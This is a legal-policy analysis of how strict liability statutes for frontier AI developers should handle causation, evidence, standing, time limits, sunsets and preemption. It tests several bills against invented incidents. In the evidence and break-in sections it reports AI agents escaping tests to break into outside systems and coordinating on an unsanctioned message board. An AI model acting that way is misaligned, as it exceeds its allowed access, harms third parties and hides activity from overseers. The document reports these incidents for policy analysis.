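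Some strangers may also have accepted the developer's terms, since in a catastrophe that kills hundreds of people, many of the victims would have had accounts with the developer for unrelated reasons. In 2024, Disney argued that a man couldn't sue over his wife's fatal allergic reaction at a restaurant in one of its resorts, partly because he had accepted an arbitration clause when he signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney dropped the argument after a public outcry. A court might well have rejected it, but an AI developer facing $10 billion in claims could keep pressing a similar argument despite the criticism.

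A good way for a state to get around arbitration agreements is to let its attorney general seek damages for victims. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement didn't stop a federal agency from suing for damages on his behalf, because the agency had never signed it. A state attorney general could make the same argument. The AI LEAD Act expressly lets attorneys general recover compensation for individuals, while the ARCH Act mentions only injunctions, civil penalties and "other appropriate relief". Adding damages for victims to the ARCH Act's list would give people a route to compensation even if they had agreed to arbitrate.

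## Deciding who may sue and what they must prove

Under strict liability, a victim who gets past the developer's contract terms doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but must still prove causation, meaning that the developer's model did the damage. The best evidence is usually the model's weights and its logs of what users asked and what the model did. The developer holds both, unless it has published the weights.

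### What strict liability leaves to prove

Suppose a model gives a patient dangerous advice after its developer skipped a round of safety tests. Under negligence, the patient must show that the tests would have caught the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or not released the model. Weil thinks this is very hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove this, but must still show whose model gave the advice and that it contributed to the harm.

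Proving that the model caused the harm is difficult when a criminal used it. Suppose a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 20% to 50%. If the attack succeeds, there is a 60% chance that the model made the difference. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not, so the developer pays all the damages. If the model had instead raised the chance from 30% to 50%, the figure would be 40% and the developer would pay nothing.

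Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts often relax the rules on causation when victims can't reasonably meet them. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. California's Supreme Court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them. But the court did this partly because the hotel was so clearly at fault. Ramakrishnan suggests that, without evidence of fault, judges might dismiss more cases for weak proof of causation, though he calls this speculative. A drafter can avoid this risk by writing the relaxed rules into the statute.

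### An attack nobody can trace

Suppose intruders wipe a freight company's booking system, which costs the company $40 million. Its investigators are sure AI agents did it, because the agents left notes for one another on the company's servers. But the traffic came through computers rented with a stolen card. Experts put the chance that the agents ran on developer A's model at 45%, on B's at 30%, on C's at 15%, and on an open-weight model from D at 10%.

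The company would lose against all four developers, because no single one is more likely than not to be responsible. The Rhode Island General Assembly's H 5224 requires that a covered model "factually and proximately caused" the injury, and its presumption covers only the model's state of mind. The ARCH Act wouldn't apply to a $40 million loss, and a $4 billion claim would also fail on causation. Joint and several liability wouldn't help, because the four developers don't belong to one chain of development.

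The company can't easily get the logs either. Discovery normally starts after the company sues, and a judge will dismiss a complaint that gives no plausible reason to blame the specific developer it names. Until a developer has reason to expect a lawsuit, it can usually delete logs on its normal schedule.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much an investigation can reveal. OpenAI reported that its own agents were responsible. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a follow-up by the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. The ARCH Act and the Rhode Island and New York bills wouldn't require a developer to tell its victim any of this.

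### Four ways to help the victim

A drafter could add all four provisions that those drafts lack: a duty to keep logs, a presumption of causation, liability by share of risk, and a rule on inferring causation from circumstances.

The statute could require developers to record which outside systems their agents contact and which model version they run on, and to search those records when a victim asks. If B's logs contain the freight company's address at the right time, B pays the $40 million. The cost of keeping these records should be modest. If ten million agents each produce a megabyte of records a day, seven years of records come to about 26,000 terabytes. At $50 per terabyte a year, storing them costs $1.3 million a year.

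A list of contacts and model versions would usually be enough to identify the developer. Full conversations would be more useful but would expose users' private lives. The federal Stored Communications Act, which stops many online services from disclosing message contents in civil cases, may also apply.

If a developer failed to keep or search its logs, the statute should have the court presume that the developer's model caused the harm. A fine is a poor way to enforce the duty to keep and search logs, because a developer whose logs would prove that it owes $40 million would rather destroy them and pay a $5 million fine.

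Similarly, the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let a court order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence and, if the provider refused, presume that it had breached its duty of care. The directive would also have presumed causation, but only between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did, so the freight company would still have had to prove whose system attacked it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

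Making all four developers disprove causation would go too far. A, B and C could clear themselves with logs, but D has no record of what strangers do with its weights, so it would pay for every attack that nobody could trace.

**Liability by share of risk.** In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them collect from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. The table applies the same rule to 100 attacks like the one on the freight company, but replaces market share with each developer's share of the risk. It assumes the experts' percentages are right.

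| | Developer A | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Harm its model caused | $1.8 billion | $400 million |
| Pays under ordinary proof | $0 | $0 |
| Pays if the likeliest developer owes everything | $4 billion | $0 |
| Pays by share of risk | $1.8 billion | $400 million |

Market share would be a worse measure for AI than for DES, because all DES pills carried the same risk, while AI models differ in risk. Suppose developer A has 45% of the market and makes its model half as likely to attack anyone. This prevents 22.5 attacks, or $900 million of harm. If the court uses market share, A still pays 45% of the cost of the remaining attacks, so it saves only $405 million. If the court uses each model's share of the risk, A saves the full $900 million. Estimating that share would require hazard tests and data from traced attacks, and experts would disagree about the estimate.

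The same tool addresses an incentive that Ramakrishnan identified. A hosted model leaves logs, while an open-weight model usually doesn't, so a developer can reduce its liability by choosing the riskier kind of release. Suppose a model would cause $50 million of harm a year if hosted and $80 million if released openly, but victims could trace only a tenth of the open version's harm. If strictly liable only for traceable harm, the developer would pay $50 million for hosting the model and $8 million for releasing it openly. Under negligence, it would at least risk a jury finding the open release careless. Under strict liability by share of risk, it would pay about $80 million for the open release.

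Courts already let juries infer carelessness from accidents that rarely happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window. A statute could similarly let them infer from the circumstances which model was responsible. If the agents' notes used a format peculiar to developer B's software, and B's model had tried the same attack in safety tests, the chance that B was responsible might rise from 30% to 60%. Allowing this inference would add almost no burden, but it fails when all the models behave alike.

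The AI LEAD Act, the Senate's product liability bill, allows this kind of inference about defects in some incidents, according to PolicyRisk. The victim must still prove proximate cause.

An evidence clause could read:

1. A developer shall keep, for seven years, records of the outside systems that its agents contact and of the model version used, and shall keep a copy of each version.
2. A person with credible evidence that an AI agent caused a loss above $100,000 may require any developer to search those records within 14 days. A neutral examiner shall review the results and disclose only what is needed to identify the model.
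3. If a developer fails to keep or search the records, the court shall presume that its model caused the loss unless the developer proves otherwise.
4. A jury may infer which model caused the loss from its behaviour, its test results and similar incidents.
5. If the evidence still identifies no single developer, each developer whose model may have caused the loss pays in proportion to the risk that its model did.

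### Who may bring the case

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act lets victims sue individually or as a class, and it also lets the state attorney general sue. H 5224 lets injured non-users sue and doesn't mention the attorney general.

Even if the statute allows class actions, a court may not let a particular case proceed as one. Federal courts, which hear many of the large multistate cases, generally require that the questions the victims share outweigh the questions specific to each victim. Five hundred people poisoned by one water plant would have a good chance of meeting that test, but a hundred patients with different illnesses and different wrong doses would have a much weaker case.

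An attorney general can help most with evidence. Many states let their attorneys general demand documents under consumer protection law before filing suit, which private victims usually can't do. The ARCH Act should grant the same power, so the attorney general could make all four developers search their logs for the freight company. But victims shouldn't have to depend on an official who may hesitate to sue one of the state's largest employers.

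Eastland reported that President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. The department would still need a law that the developer had broken.

### A "violation" of a section that forbids nothing

The ARCH Act gives a claim to anyone who suffers catastrophic harm "from a violation of §5". But section 5 declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers pay for the harm, without forbidding anything that a developer could violate. A developer could therefore argue that victims must first identify a wrongful act, which would bring fault back in. A court would probably reject that argument, because the same section imposes liability "without regard to fault".

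The civil penalties are harder to make workable. They are capped at $5 million "per violation", unless the violation involves critical infrastructure. Courts tend to read penalty clauses narrowly, and a judge would have to decide what the developer had done wrong and how many times. For a model that kills 200 people, the maximum penalty is $5 million if the deaths count as one violation and $1 billion if each counts separately.

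Drafters can define who may bring a private claim as "any person who suffers harm for which a developer is liable under section 5". Penalties should apply to conduct a developer can avoid, such as destroying logs or training a model without the required insurance, and the statute should set a daily amount. Penalties in infrastructure cases also need a limit, because an unlimited penalty is open to challenge under the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

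Penalties can also reduce what victims recover. If a developer with $2 billion owes victims $10 billion, a $1 billion penalty that the state collects first cuts their recovery in half. The statute should require the developer to pay victims before it pays penalties to the state.

### Time limits

The ARCH Act gives victims six years to sue from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. H 5224 has no time limit of its own, so Rhode Island's general limits would apply, usually three years for personal injury.

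The six-year period can run out before the victim knows whom to sue, because it starts when the victim discovers the injury. The freight company knows about its loss on the first day. If a whistleblower reveals in the seventh year that B's agents were responsible, the company can no longer sue.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive handles this better because its three-year limit starts only once the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The ARCH Act has no outer limit, which helps people who fall ill decades after an engineered pathogen escapes but makes insurance harder to price. A drafter could keep the six-year limit, start it when the victim can identify the developer, and add a 25-year outer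 limit that doesn't apply to developers that hid their role.

### Models released before the law

H 5224 would take effect on passage. The ARCH Act would take effect 90 days after enactment, although each state can change that number. Neither text specifies whether it covers harm from models that developers had already released by then.

Courts usually presume that a new law doesn't attach new liability to past conduct, so harm that happened before the effective date would almost certainly be excluded. If a model released before that date causes harm after it, the developer would argue that it had already finished the activity the ARCH Act calls dangerous, which is "development, training, and release". Victims would reply that the Act makes developers liable for harm, and that this harm happened after the Act took effect.

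The statute should treat hosted and open-weight models differently. The developer of a hosted model can withdraw it or add safeguards during the 90 days, so it should pay for any harm the model causes after that. Nobody can recall open weights, and liability can't deter a release that has already happened. Exempting existing open-weight releases would leave some victims without a strict liability claim, but would avoid the strongest constitutional objection.

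The cut-off for that exemption should be the date the bill is introduced, not the date it takes effect. With the later date, a developer that expected its open-weight model to cause $80 million of harm a year could avoid $400 million of liability over the Act's five-year period by publishing the weights on day 89. The earlier date would remove most of this incentive to rush, and developers would still have had notice. The statute should also specify whether deaths before the effective date count towards the ARCH Act's twelve-month total. Excluding them would be simpler and easier to defend.

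### Which other claims survive

A savings clause specifies which existing legal claims a new statute leaves in place. The ARCH Act has a broad one, which preserves all claims under state law, including negligence, product liability, fraud and breach of warranty.

The preserved negligence claims may be stronger than Weil expects. Ramakrishnan disputes his view that courts won't question the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a developer should never have released a dangerous model.

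Keeping negligence claims also gives victims a reason to investigate, because proof of serious misconduct in a negligence case can bring punitive damages. Under strict liability alone, victims can win without finding out what happened inside the company, so the public may never learn about it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His family alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety researchers.

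The future of product liability claims is less certain, because courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. A federal trial court treated chatbots as products in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's companion bill would settle the question by designating frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

H 5224 has no savings clause to preserve other claims. Negligence claims would probably survive anyway, since courts don't usually read a statute as abolishing common-law claims unless it does so clearly. Rhode Island's 2026 bill would abolish some common-law claims because its defences are "absolute". A drafter should include a savings clause and add that nobody can collect twice for the same loss.

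A federal statute also has to specify which state laws it overrides. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson. Because the bill requires a defect, developers could still argue that it conflicts with a state law that doesn't. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would override certain state AI rules but let states offer greater protection. Barnes & Thornburg thinks its savings clause may leave substantial room for "generally applicable" state laws, but a statute written only for frontier developers wouldn't be generally applicable. If Trahan wants state laws like the ARCH Act to survive alongside the CLAIM Act, her final text should expressly preserve state laws that impose strict liability on AI developers.

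## Deciding when the statute expires or is reviewed

A strict liability statute passed in 2027 would apply to models that nobody has designed yet. Legislators who doubt that it will suit those models can plan for changes in four ways, which differ in what happens if the legislature takes no further action.

| Device | Example | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause: the law expires on a set date unless renewed | Price-Anderson Act | The law ends, at least for new activity |
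| Review clause: an agency must study the law and report | SB 53's yearly recommendations on its definitions | The law stays as it is |
| Updating power: an agency may change the definitions | SB 1047's power to reset its compute thresholds | The agency can still adjust the law |
| Switch-off clause: a state law ends when federal law arrives | Illinois's SB 3444 | The law lasts until Congress or a federal agency acts |

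The Rhode Island bills, New York's A 8833 and the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act have no expiry or review clause. Wu's report on Trahan's CLAIM Act covers who can sue but not how long the law would last, and Trahan could still add either clause.

### Whether to set an expiry date

The best reason for a sunset clause is that the case for strict liability could weaken. If developers learned to make frontier models reliably safe, or thousands of companies trained them, the activity might no longer count as abnormally dangerous. The usual argument, that AI changes too fast for permanent rules, applies less to strict liability than to most rules because strict liability doesn't tell developers which precautions to take. Compute thresholds do go out of date quickly, but legislators can update them without letting the whole statute expire.

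A sunset also forces legislators to reconsider the statute, but they may have little evidence to go on. In the earlier example of five developers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, a five-year statute limited to catastrophes has an 88% chance of expiring before one occurs. Supporters and opponents would then disagree about whether the law had worked or had been unnecessary.

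Five years is also short for insurers. The market for insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. An insurer has little reason to hire AI inspectors for a line of business that may soon disappear.

An expiry date may still help a bill pass, because a doubtful legislator can vote for a trial period. But it also lets opponents end the law by blocking its renewal, even if they lack the votes to repeal it. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons is a discouraging example for supporters of strict liability. Its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to win votes, and Congress let the ban expire in September 2004.

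### Two laws that Congress kept renewing

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, in 1957, it set a ten-year term because it expected private insurers to learn enough in that time to cover reactors without the act. They didn't, and Congress renewed it in 1965, 1975, 1988, 2005 and 2024, with a stopgap extension in 2003. The current term runs to the end of 2065.

Some of these renewals improved the scheme considerably. In 1975, Congress began replacing the government's indemnity with the layer of coverage that all operators share. In 1988, it raised each reactor's maximum contribution to that layer from $5 million to $63 million and linked it to inflation. The deadlines gave Congress a reason to reopen the law, though it might have made these changes anyway.

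Congress also missed the deadline in 1987 and 2002. Neither lapse left existing plants without cover, because the expiry date applies only to reactors licensed after it.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 and set it to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the programme in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, and the 2019 renewal runs until the end of 2027.

Most business insurance policies last a year, so one sold in July 2014 would outlast the programme, which was due to end that December. Insurers responded by adding conditional exclusions, which would remove or reduce terrorism cover if the programme lapsed. They had done the same before the 2005 deadline. In April 2014, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported that doubt about renewal had already tightened the market. In December, the House voted 417 to 7 for renewal, but Senator Tom Coburn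 blocked the bill, and the programme lapsed for 12 days.

An AI statute with a government backstop would face the same problem if the backstop could expire before developers' insurance policies did. The statute should keep the backstop in force until every policy sold under it has ended.

These histories probably make renewal look easier than it would be for strict liability. Nuclear operators wanted Price-Anderson renewed because it limits what they pay, and insurers and property owners wanted the terrorism programme renewed because the government bears part of their losses. AI developers would mostly want a strict liability statute to expire, so the 1994 weapons ban may be the better guide. A drafter should therefore prefer regular reviews to an expiry date.

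### Harm after the expiry date

If the legislature insists on an expiry date, the statute must specify what survives it. Suppose the statute expires on 31 December 2032. A developer publishes a model's weights in 2031, and the model causes a catastrophe in 2035. The drafter could preserve one of three things:

- **Lawsuits.** "This Act expires on December 31, 2032, except for actions filed on or before that date."
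- **Harms.** "This Act expires on December 31, 2032, but continues to apply to harm that occurs on or before that date, whenever the action is filed."
- **Releases.** "This Act expires on December 31, 2032, but continues to apply to harm caused by a model released on or before that date, whenever the harm occurs."

| What the clause preserves | Harm in November 2032, suit in 2033 | Harm in 2035 |
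|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | No claim | No claim |
| Harms | Victim can sue | No claim |
| Releases | Victim can sue | Victim can sue |

The first version is unfair because someone injured in November 2032 would have only weeks to find a lawyer, identify the model and file a case.

A statute that doesn't say which claims survive its expiry is also risky. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, proposed a three-year ban on certain new state AI rules, after which that section would have "no further force or effect". That wording is adequate for ending a ban, but if a liability statute used it, a developer would argue that it also ended claims for harm that had already happened. A general federal law preserves liabilities "incurred" under a temporary statute unless that statute provides otherwise, but a developer whose model hasn't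 yet hurt anyone has probably not incurred any. State rules vary, so a state drafter shouldn't rely on them.

The choice between harms and releases also affects what developers do before 2032. The open-weight model in the earlier example would cause $80 million of expected harm a year, or $400 million over five years. If the clause preserves liability only for harms that occur before the statute expires, a developer that publishes the weights at the start of 2031 expects to pay for two years of harm, or $160 million. A developer that publishes them a year later expects to pay $80 million. Developers therefore have less incentive to be careful well before the statute expires.

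If the clause preserves liability for releases made before the statute expires, the developer expects to pay the full $400 million for publishing the weights on any day up to the deadline, and nothing for publishing them the next day. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer $50 million. A developer ready to publish in October 2032 would wait three months, losing $150 million to save $400 million. A developer ready in January 2032 would not wait, because a year's delay would cost $600 million. The clause therefore gives developers a reason to wait only in the last eight months, and renewing the statute a year early would remove that reason.

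The release clause is clearly better for open weights, and it is close to what Congress did with nuclear reactors. However, it commits insurers for a long time. Under the ARCH Act's time limits, weights published on the last day of 2032 could create liability for harm that occurs until the end of 2037, and plaintiffs could sue until 2043 or later.

For hosted models, the statute should instead look to when the model produced the output or took the action that led to the harm. The release date would mean little, because a developer could withdraw a model in December 2032 and offer a nearly identical one in January. If a terrorist used a hosted model in November 2032 to design a pathogen and released it in 2034, the developer should still be liable.

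A combined clause could read:

1. This Act expires on December 31, 2032.
2. It continues to apply to harm, whenever the harm occurs, caused by (a) model weights that a developer published or lost to theft on or before that date, or (b) anything a hosted model did on or before that date. Any other time limits in this Act still apply.
3. Every duty under this Act to keep records, insurance or funds for such harm also continues.

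Without the third paragraph, a developer could delete its agents' logs on 1 January 2033 and leave victims with a right to sue but no evidence.

### Keeping the definitions current

California's SB 53 has the mildest review clause for frontier AI, because the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Some drafts would let an agency make changes itself. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have authorised the Secretary of Commerce to update key definitions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Ball would give the Federal Trade Commission narrower powers, such as deciding how to count a developer's monthly users.

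The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed that discussion draft in July, has the most detailed updating clause. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations.

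But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though the bill directs her to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If more efficient training kept a dangerous model below 10^26 operations, she would have no power to extend the definition to cover it.

A liability statute could copy this clause almost verbatim, replacing "increase" with "change". It should also copy the bill's instruction to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. An agency needs such a standard to decide who is strictly liable for billions of dollars, and a court needs it to review the agency's decision.

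### When federal law arrives

A state may want its statute to stop applying if Congress passes a better one. Illinois's SB 3444 would "no longer apply" once a federal law or regulation set "overlapping requirements" for developers of frontier models. Ending SB 3444 would restore ordinary tort claims because the bill shields developers from liability, but the same clause in a strict liability statute would take claims away from victims.

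The bill's wording on overlapping requirements is too vague to copy. A federal duty to publish safety reports might count as overlapping, even though it wouldn't compensate anyone. The bill also doesn't specify who decides whether requirements overlap, or what happens to a case already in court.

Illinois's switch-off clause also does not account for a temporary federal law. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the block, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Developers could have argued that the ARCH Act was such a law, since it declares the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous. When a federal block ends, a state law that it made unenforceable can usually take effect again, but a state law with Illinois's clause might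 be permanently void.

A state should therefore suspend its statute instead of ending it:

"This Act is suspended while federal law gives victims of the same harm a right to at least equal compensation without proof of fault. The suspension does not affect liability for harm from releases made before the suspension or from a hosted model's conduct before the suspension."

The federal draft used a sunset for the opposite purpose, to end a restriction on the states after three years. If Congress did nothing, the states would have regained their power. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to stay engaged. DLA Piper notes that the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years, which would have given supporters of regulation a reason to want a new law too.

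The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and it dropped the time limit on that bar. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this would restrict states permanently. Strict liability for damages doesn't obviously fall under any of the barred categories, but a state duty to report near misses probably does, and a duty to show test results to an insurer might.

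If a legislature offers developers a liability cap or a safe harbour to get a bill passed, drafters should put the expiry date on that concession rather than on the whole statute. Developers would then have to persuade legislators to renew it, and victims would keep their claims if legislators did nothing.

### What a review should measure

A review every two years would suit a permanent statute. Someone other than the developers or their insurers should conduct it. The FRONTIER Act would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report each year on the market for independent AI auditors, including their number, capacity and independence from the industry. A liability statute could order a similar study of AI insurance, along with four other subjects:

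- **Incidents.** The reviewer should count harms and near misses relative to how much people use the models. If incidents rise from 40 to 60 while use triples, the rate has halved.
- **Claims paid.** Low payments could mean that models did little harm or that victims couldn't prove their cases. The reviewer needs to compare payments with the losses people reported, and to see confidential settlements.
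- **Insurance prices.** A fall in premiums from 3% to 2% of the cover is good news only if the policies still cover the same harms. Insurers might have excluded engineered pathogens in the meantime.
- **Models that escaped the definitions.** If 12 models reached a listed hazard level and the statute covered only seven, the agency should change the thresholds or explain why not.

The reviewer should also ask developers which useful models they withheld because of the statute. Developers have a reason to exaggerate, but the reviewer can check whether they released the same models in places without strict liability.

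A legislature can still ignore a review. Price-Anderson addressed this by requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report by the end of 2021, four years before the act was due to expire. A statute without an expiry date could instead require a committee hearing and a vote on the reviewer's recommendations within six months. Legislatures can usually waive such rules, but they would have to do so openly.

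## Testing the drafts on three incidents

Gaps in a statute are easier to see when it has to decide a particular case. These three cases are invented, although the break-in resembles incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026:

- Break-in: a developer is testing an agent internally. The agent enters another company's computers and causes $40 million in losses, which nobody intended.
- Outbreak: a user deliberately gets a model's help to spread a pathogen, and 150 people die.
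- Power cut: a firm worth $2 million spends $300,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model, and a utility uses the result to run its grid. The model makes errors that a careful engineer would have avoided, which cause $400 million in property damage and a two-day power cut. The firm and the utility were both careful and had no reason to expect the errors.

The table gives each answer twice, first for an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and then for one trained with 5 × 10^25. The smaller figure is realistic for a frontier model, given Kaplan's disclosure about Claude. The table assumes that 10^26 operations cost $100 million and that the developer has never done a larger training run. "Nobody" means nobody is strictly liable under the draft.

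| Incident | Operations | H 5224 (Rhode Island, 2025) | A 8833 (New York, 2025) | H 8052 (Rhode Island, 2026) | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 2 × 10^26 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | The developer | Nobody |
| Break-in | 5 × 10^25 | Nobody | Nobody | The developer | Nobody |
| Outbreak | 2 × 10^26 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | The developer, unless the user's crime breaks the chain of causation |
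| Outbreak | 5 × 10^25 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Power cut | 2 × 10^26 | The original developer | Unclear | The firm, and probably the original developer | The original developer, if the power cut is a "significant disruption" |
| Power cut | 5 × 10^25 | Nobody | Nobody | The firm, and probably the original developer | Nobody |

The smaller figure changes six of the twelve answers. None of the six is under H 8052, which has no compute threshold. Two are under the ARCH Act, which applies its compute test to the company, so they would change back if the developer had ever made another run above 10^26.

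Trahan's CLAIM Act would probably make the developer pay for the break-in, going by Stanciuc's account of the draft. The outcomes for the other two incidents depend on how the final text defines an agent. A chatbot that only answers a terrorist's questions might not count as an agent, and the firm's fine-tuned model might count as the firm's agent instead of the original developer's.

### The break-in

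When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to The Record. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, which it did not name. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that two of them told Anthropic they hadn't noticed, and mentions no dollar losses or payments to the victims. A right to sue would have been useless to those two organisations if Anthropic had not told them about the intrusions.

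The break-in meets the human-conduct test in the Rhode Island and New York bills, because a person who did the same would have committed a tort. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test it had set them. The lack of malice wouldn't help a developer much. A student who breaks into a school office to find exam answers is trespassing even if he bears the school no malice.

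It is harder to say who the "user" is. Under H 5224 and A 8833, the developer is strictly liable only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct. In an internal test, only the developer's own staff use the model. After the July disclosures, any frontier developer could anticipate that an agent might escape from a test. The developer could therefore argue that it isn't strictly liable because it should have anticipated the break-in.

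The victim would reply that the bills treat developers, users and intermediaries as separate parties, and a court would probably agree. If it didn't, the victim would have to prove negligence. Changing "the user" to "any user other than the developer" would settle this.

The same argument is nearly useless under H 8052, because the developer would have to argue that its own negligence caused the break-in, and it would then lose an ordinary negligence case.

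The break-in also shows three smaller problems in the 2025 bills:

- They cover only non-users. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack, Fortune reports. Had the agents run on the same Anthropic model, Anthropic could have called Hugging Face a user. The bills should cover anyone who wasn't using the model in the interaction that caused the harm.
- They cover only injuries that would count as "actual harm" in a negligence case. If the agent wiped the victim's servers, the sales lost while they were down would usually count. If it only copied data, the developer could argue that the $40 million is purely financial loss, which negligence law often excludes. The bills should expressly cover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion.
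- They cover a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Developers test models during training, so an agent could escape when a planned run of 2 × 10^26 had used only 8 × 10^25. The bills should count the compute that the developer intends to use, as SB 53 does.

A $40 million loss is 4% of the ARCH Act's property threshold, so the victim has no claim under the Act unless the agent also disrupted critical infrastructure. The liability clause covers harm from any frontier model, so it doesn't matter that the developer hadn't released this one.

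The Future of Life Institute's companion bill, which treats frontier models as products, might not help either. Product liability usually applies to goods someone has sold or supplied, and this model was still in testing. The institute wrote both bills around the time of the July disclosures, yet the victim of a similar break-in might get nothing under either. The victim's best remaining argument would be the common-law one, citing the ARCH Act's declaration that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous.

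### The outbreak

The outbreak gives the opposite result. A person who knowingly helped the terrorist would have committed a crime, so the model's conduct meets the human-conduct test. But the user intended that conduct, which rules out strict liability under all three state bills regardless of the model's size.

The families could still sue the developer for negligence, except perhaps under H 8052, whose defences are absolute. If the terrorist passed off his questions as university coursework, and a careful human tutor would also have helped him, the developer could claim such a defence even if it had known for months that its system for spotting suspicious users was broken.

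The ARCH Act covers the outbreak because it has no exception for misuse, although the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime broke the chain of causation.

The deaths would probably be spread over several states, perhaps only some of which had passed the Act. The Future of Life Institute's text applies if one resident of the enacting state suffered the harm, if any of the harm occurred there, or if the developer offered the model for sale there. Read literally, the last condition could let one state's law decide claims over all 150 deaths, even if every victim lived and died elsewhere.

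That probably goes too far. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Kansas couldn't apply its own law to claims with no significant connection to Kansas. But the Act's count of deaths has no geographical limit. If three of the dead lived in the enacting state, their families could rely on the other 147 deaths to reach the threshold, even if the other families couldn't sue under the Act. A drafter should keep counting deaths outside the state and say so expressly, because otherwise a small state's residents would almost never qualify.

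### The power cut

Under H 5224, the original developer's liability depends on how much the fine-tuning cost. If it cost $300,000, the firm's version is a "covered model derivative", so the original developer owes the full $400 million. If it cost $5 million, the version would fall into the gap between the bill's definitions. If the original model was trained with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the cost of fine-tuning doesn't matter, because a copy of an uncovered model can't be a covered model derivative.

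A 8833 has no derivative clause, so its answer is clear only for the smaller model, where it is nobody.

Rhode Island's H 8052 makes the firm liable because the firm fine-tuned the model, although the firm could argue that the bill's faulty definition of fine-tuning doesn't apply to it. The original developer would argue that it had trained a different AI system. The bill leaves room for this argument because it makes "developers" liable for injuries caused by "an artificial intelligence system" without specifying whose system. Read literally, the bill would make every developer liable for every system, which no court would accept.

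The victims can reasonably reply that the bill releases developers if a company that fine-tuned the system was negligent, and that this release would be largely pointless if the original developer weren't otherwise liable for fine-tuned versions. If the court agrees, the victims can collect the full $400 million from either company. The fine-tuning company has only $2 million, so the original developer would pay at least $398 million.

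Under the ARCH Act, $400 million of damage is too little to qualify, so the claim depends on the critical infrastructure clause. A two-day power cut across half a state would almost certainly be a "significant disruption". If the power cut affected only one small town, the developer could argue that it had no debilitating effect on the country or the state.

Even if the power cut qualifies, the developer may not owe the whole $400 million. The Act defines catastrophic harm as harm "that results in" a significant disruption. Suppose the model burned out $150 million worth of transformers, and the resulting power cut caused $250 million of damage from frozen pipes. On a literal reading, the developer owes only the $150 million, because the pipe damage resulted from the disruption rather than causing it. A court might well read the clause more generously, but replacing "that results in" with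 "that includes or results from" would remove the doubt.

### The undefined term "high-capability AI model"

The ARCH Act never defines "high-capability AI model", though it uses the term in its exclusion for single-task models, its clause on open-weight releases and its list of exempt parties. The omission does little harm in the list, because the section's opening words already exempt everyone outside the chain of development, but it could determine the outcome of the power-cut case.

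The most likely explanation is an incomplete edit. The exclusion for single-task models appears inside the definition of "frontier AI model", so "high-capability AI model" was probably an earlier name for the same thing. The Act's numbered definitions also skip from (3) to (5). Because they are in alphabetical order, the missing definition was probably for a different term, one that falls between "chain of development" and "frontier AI developer", perhaps "deployer".

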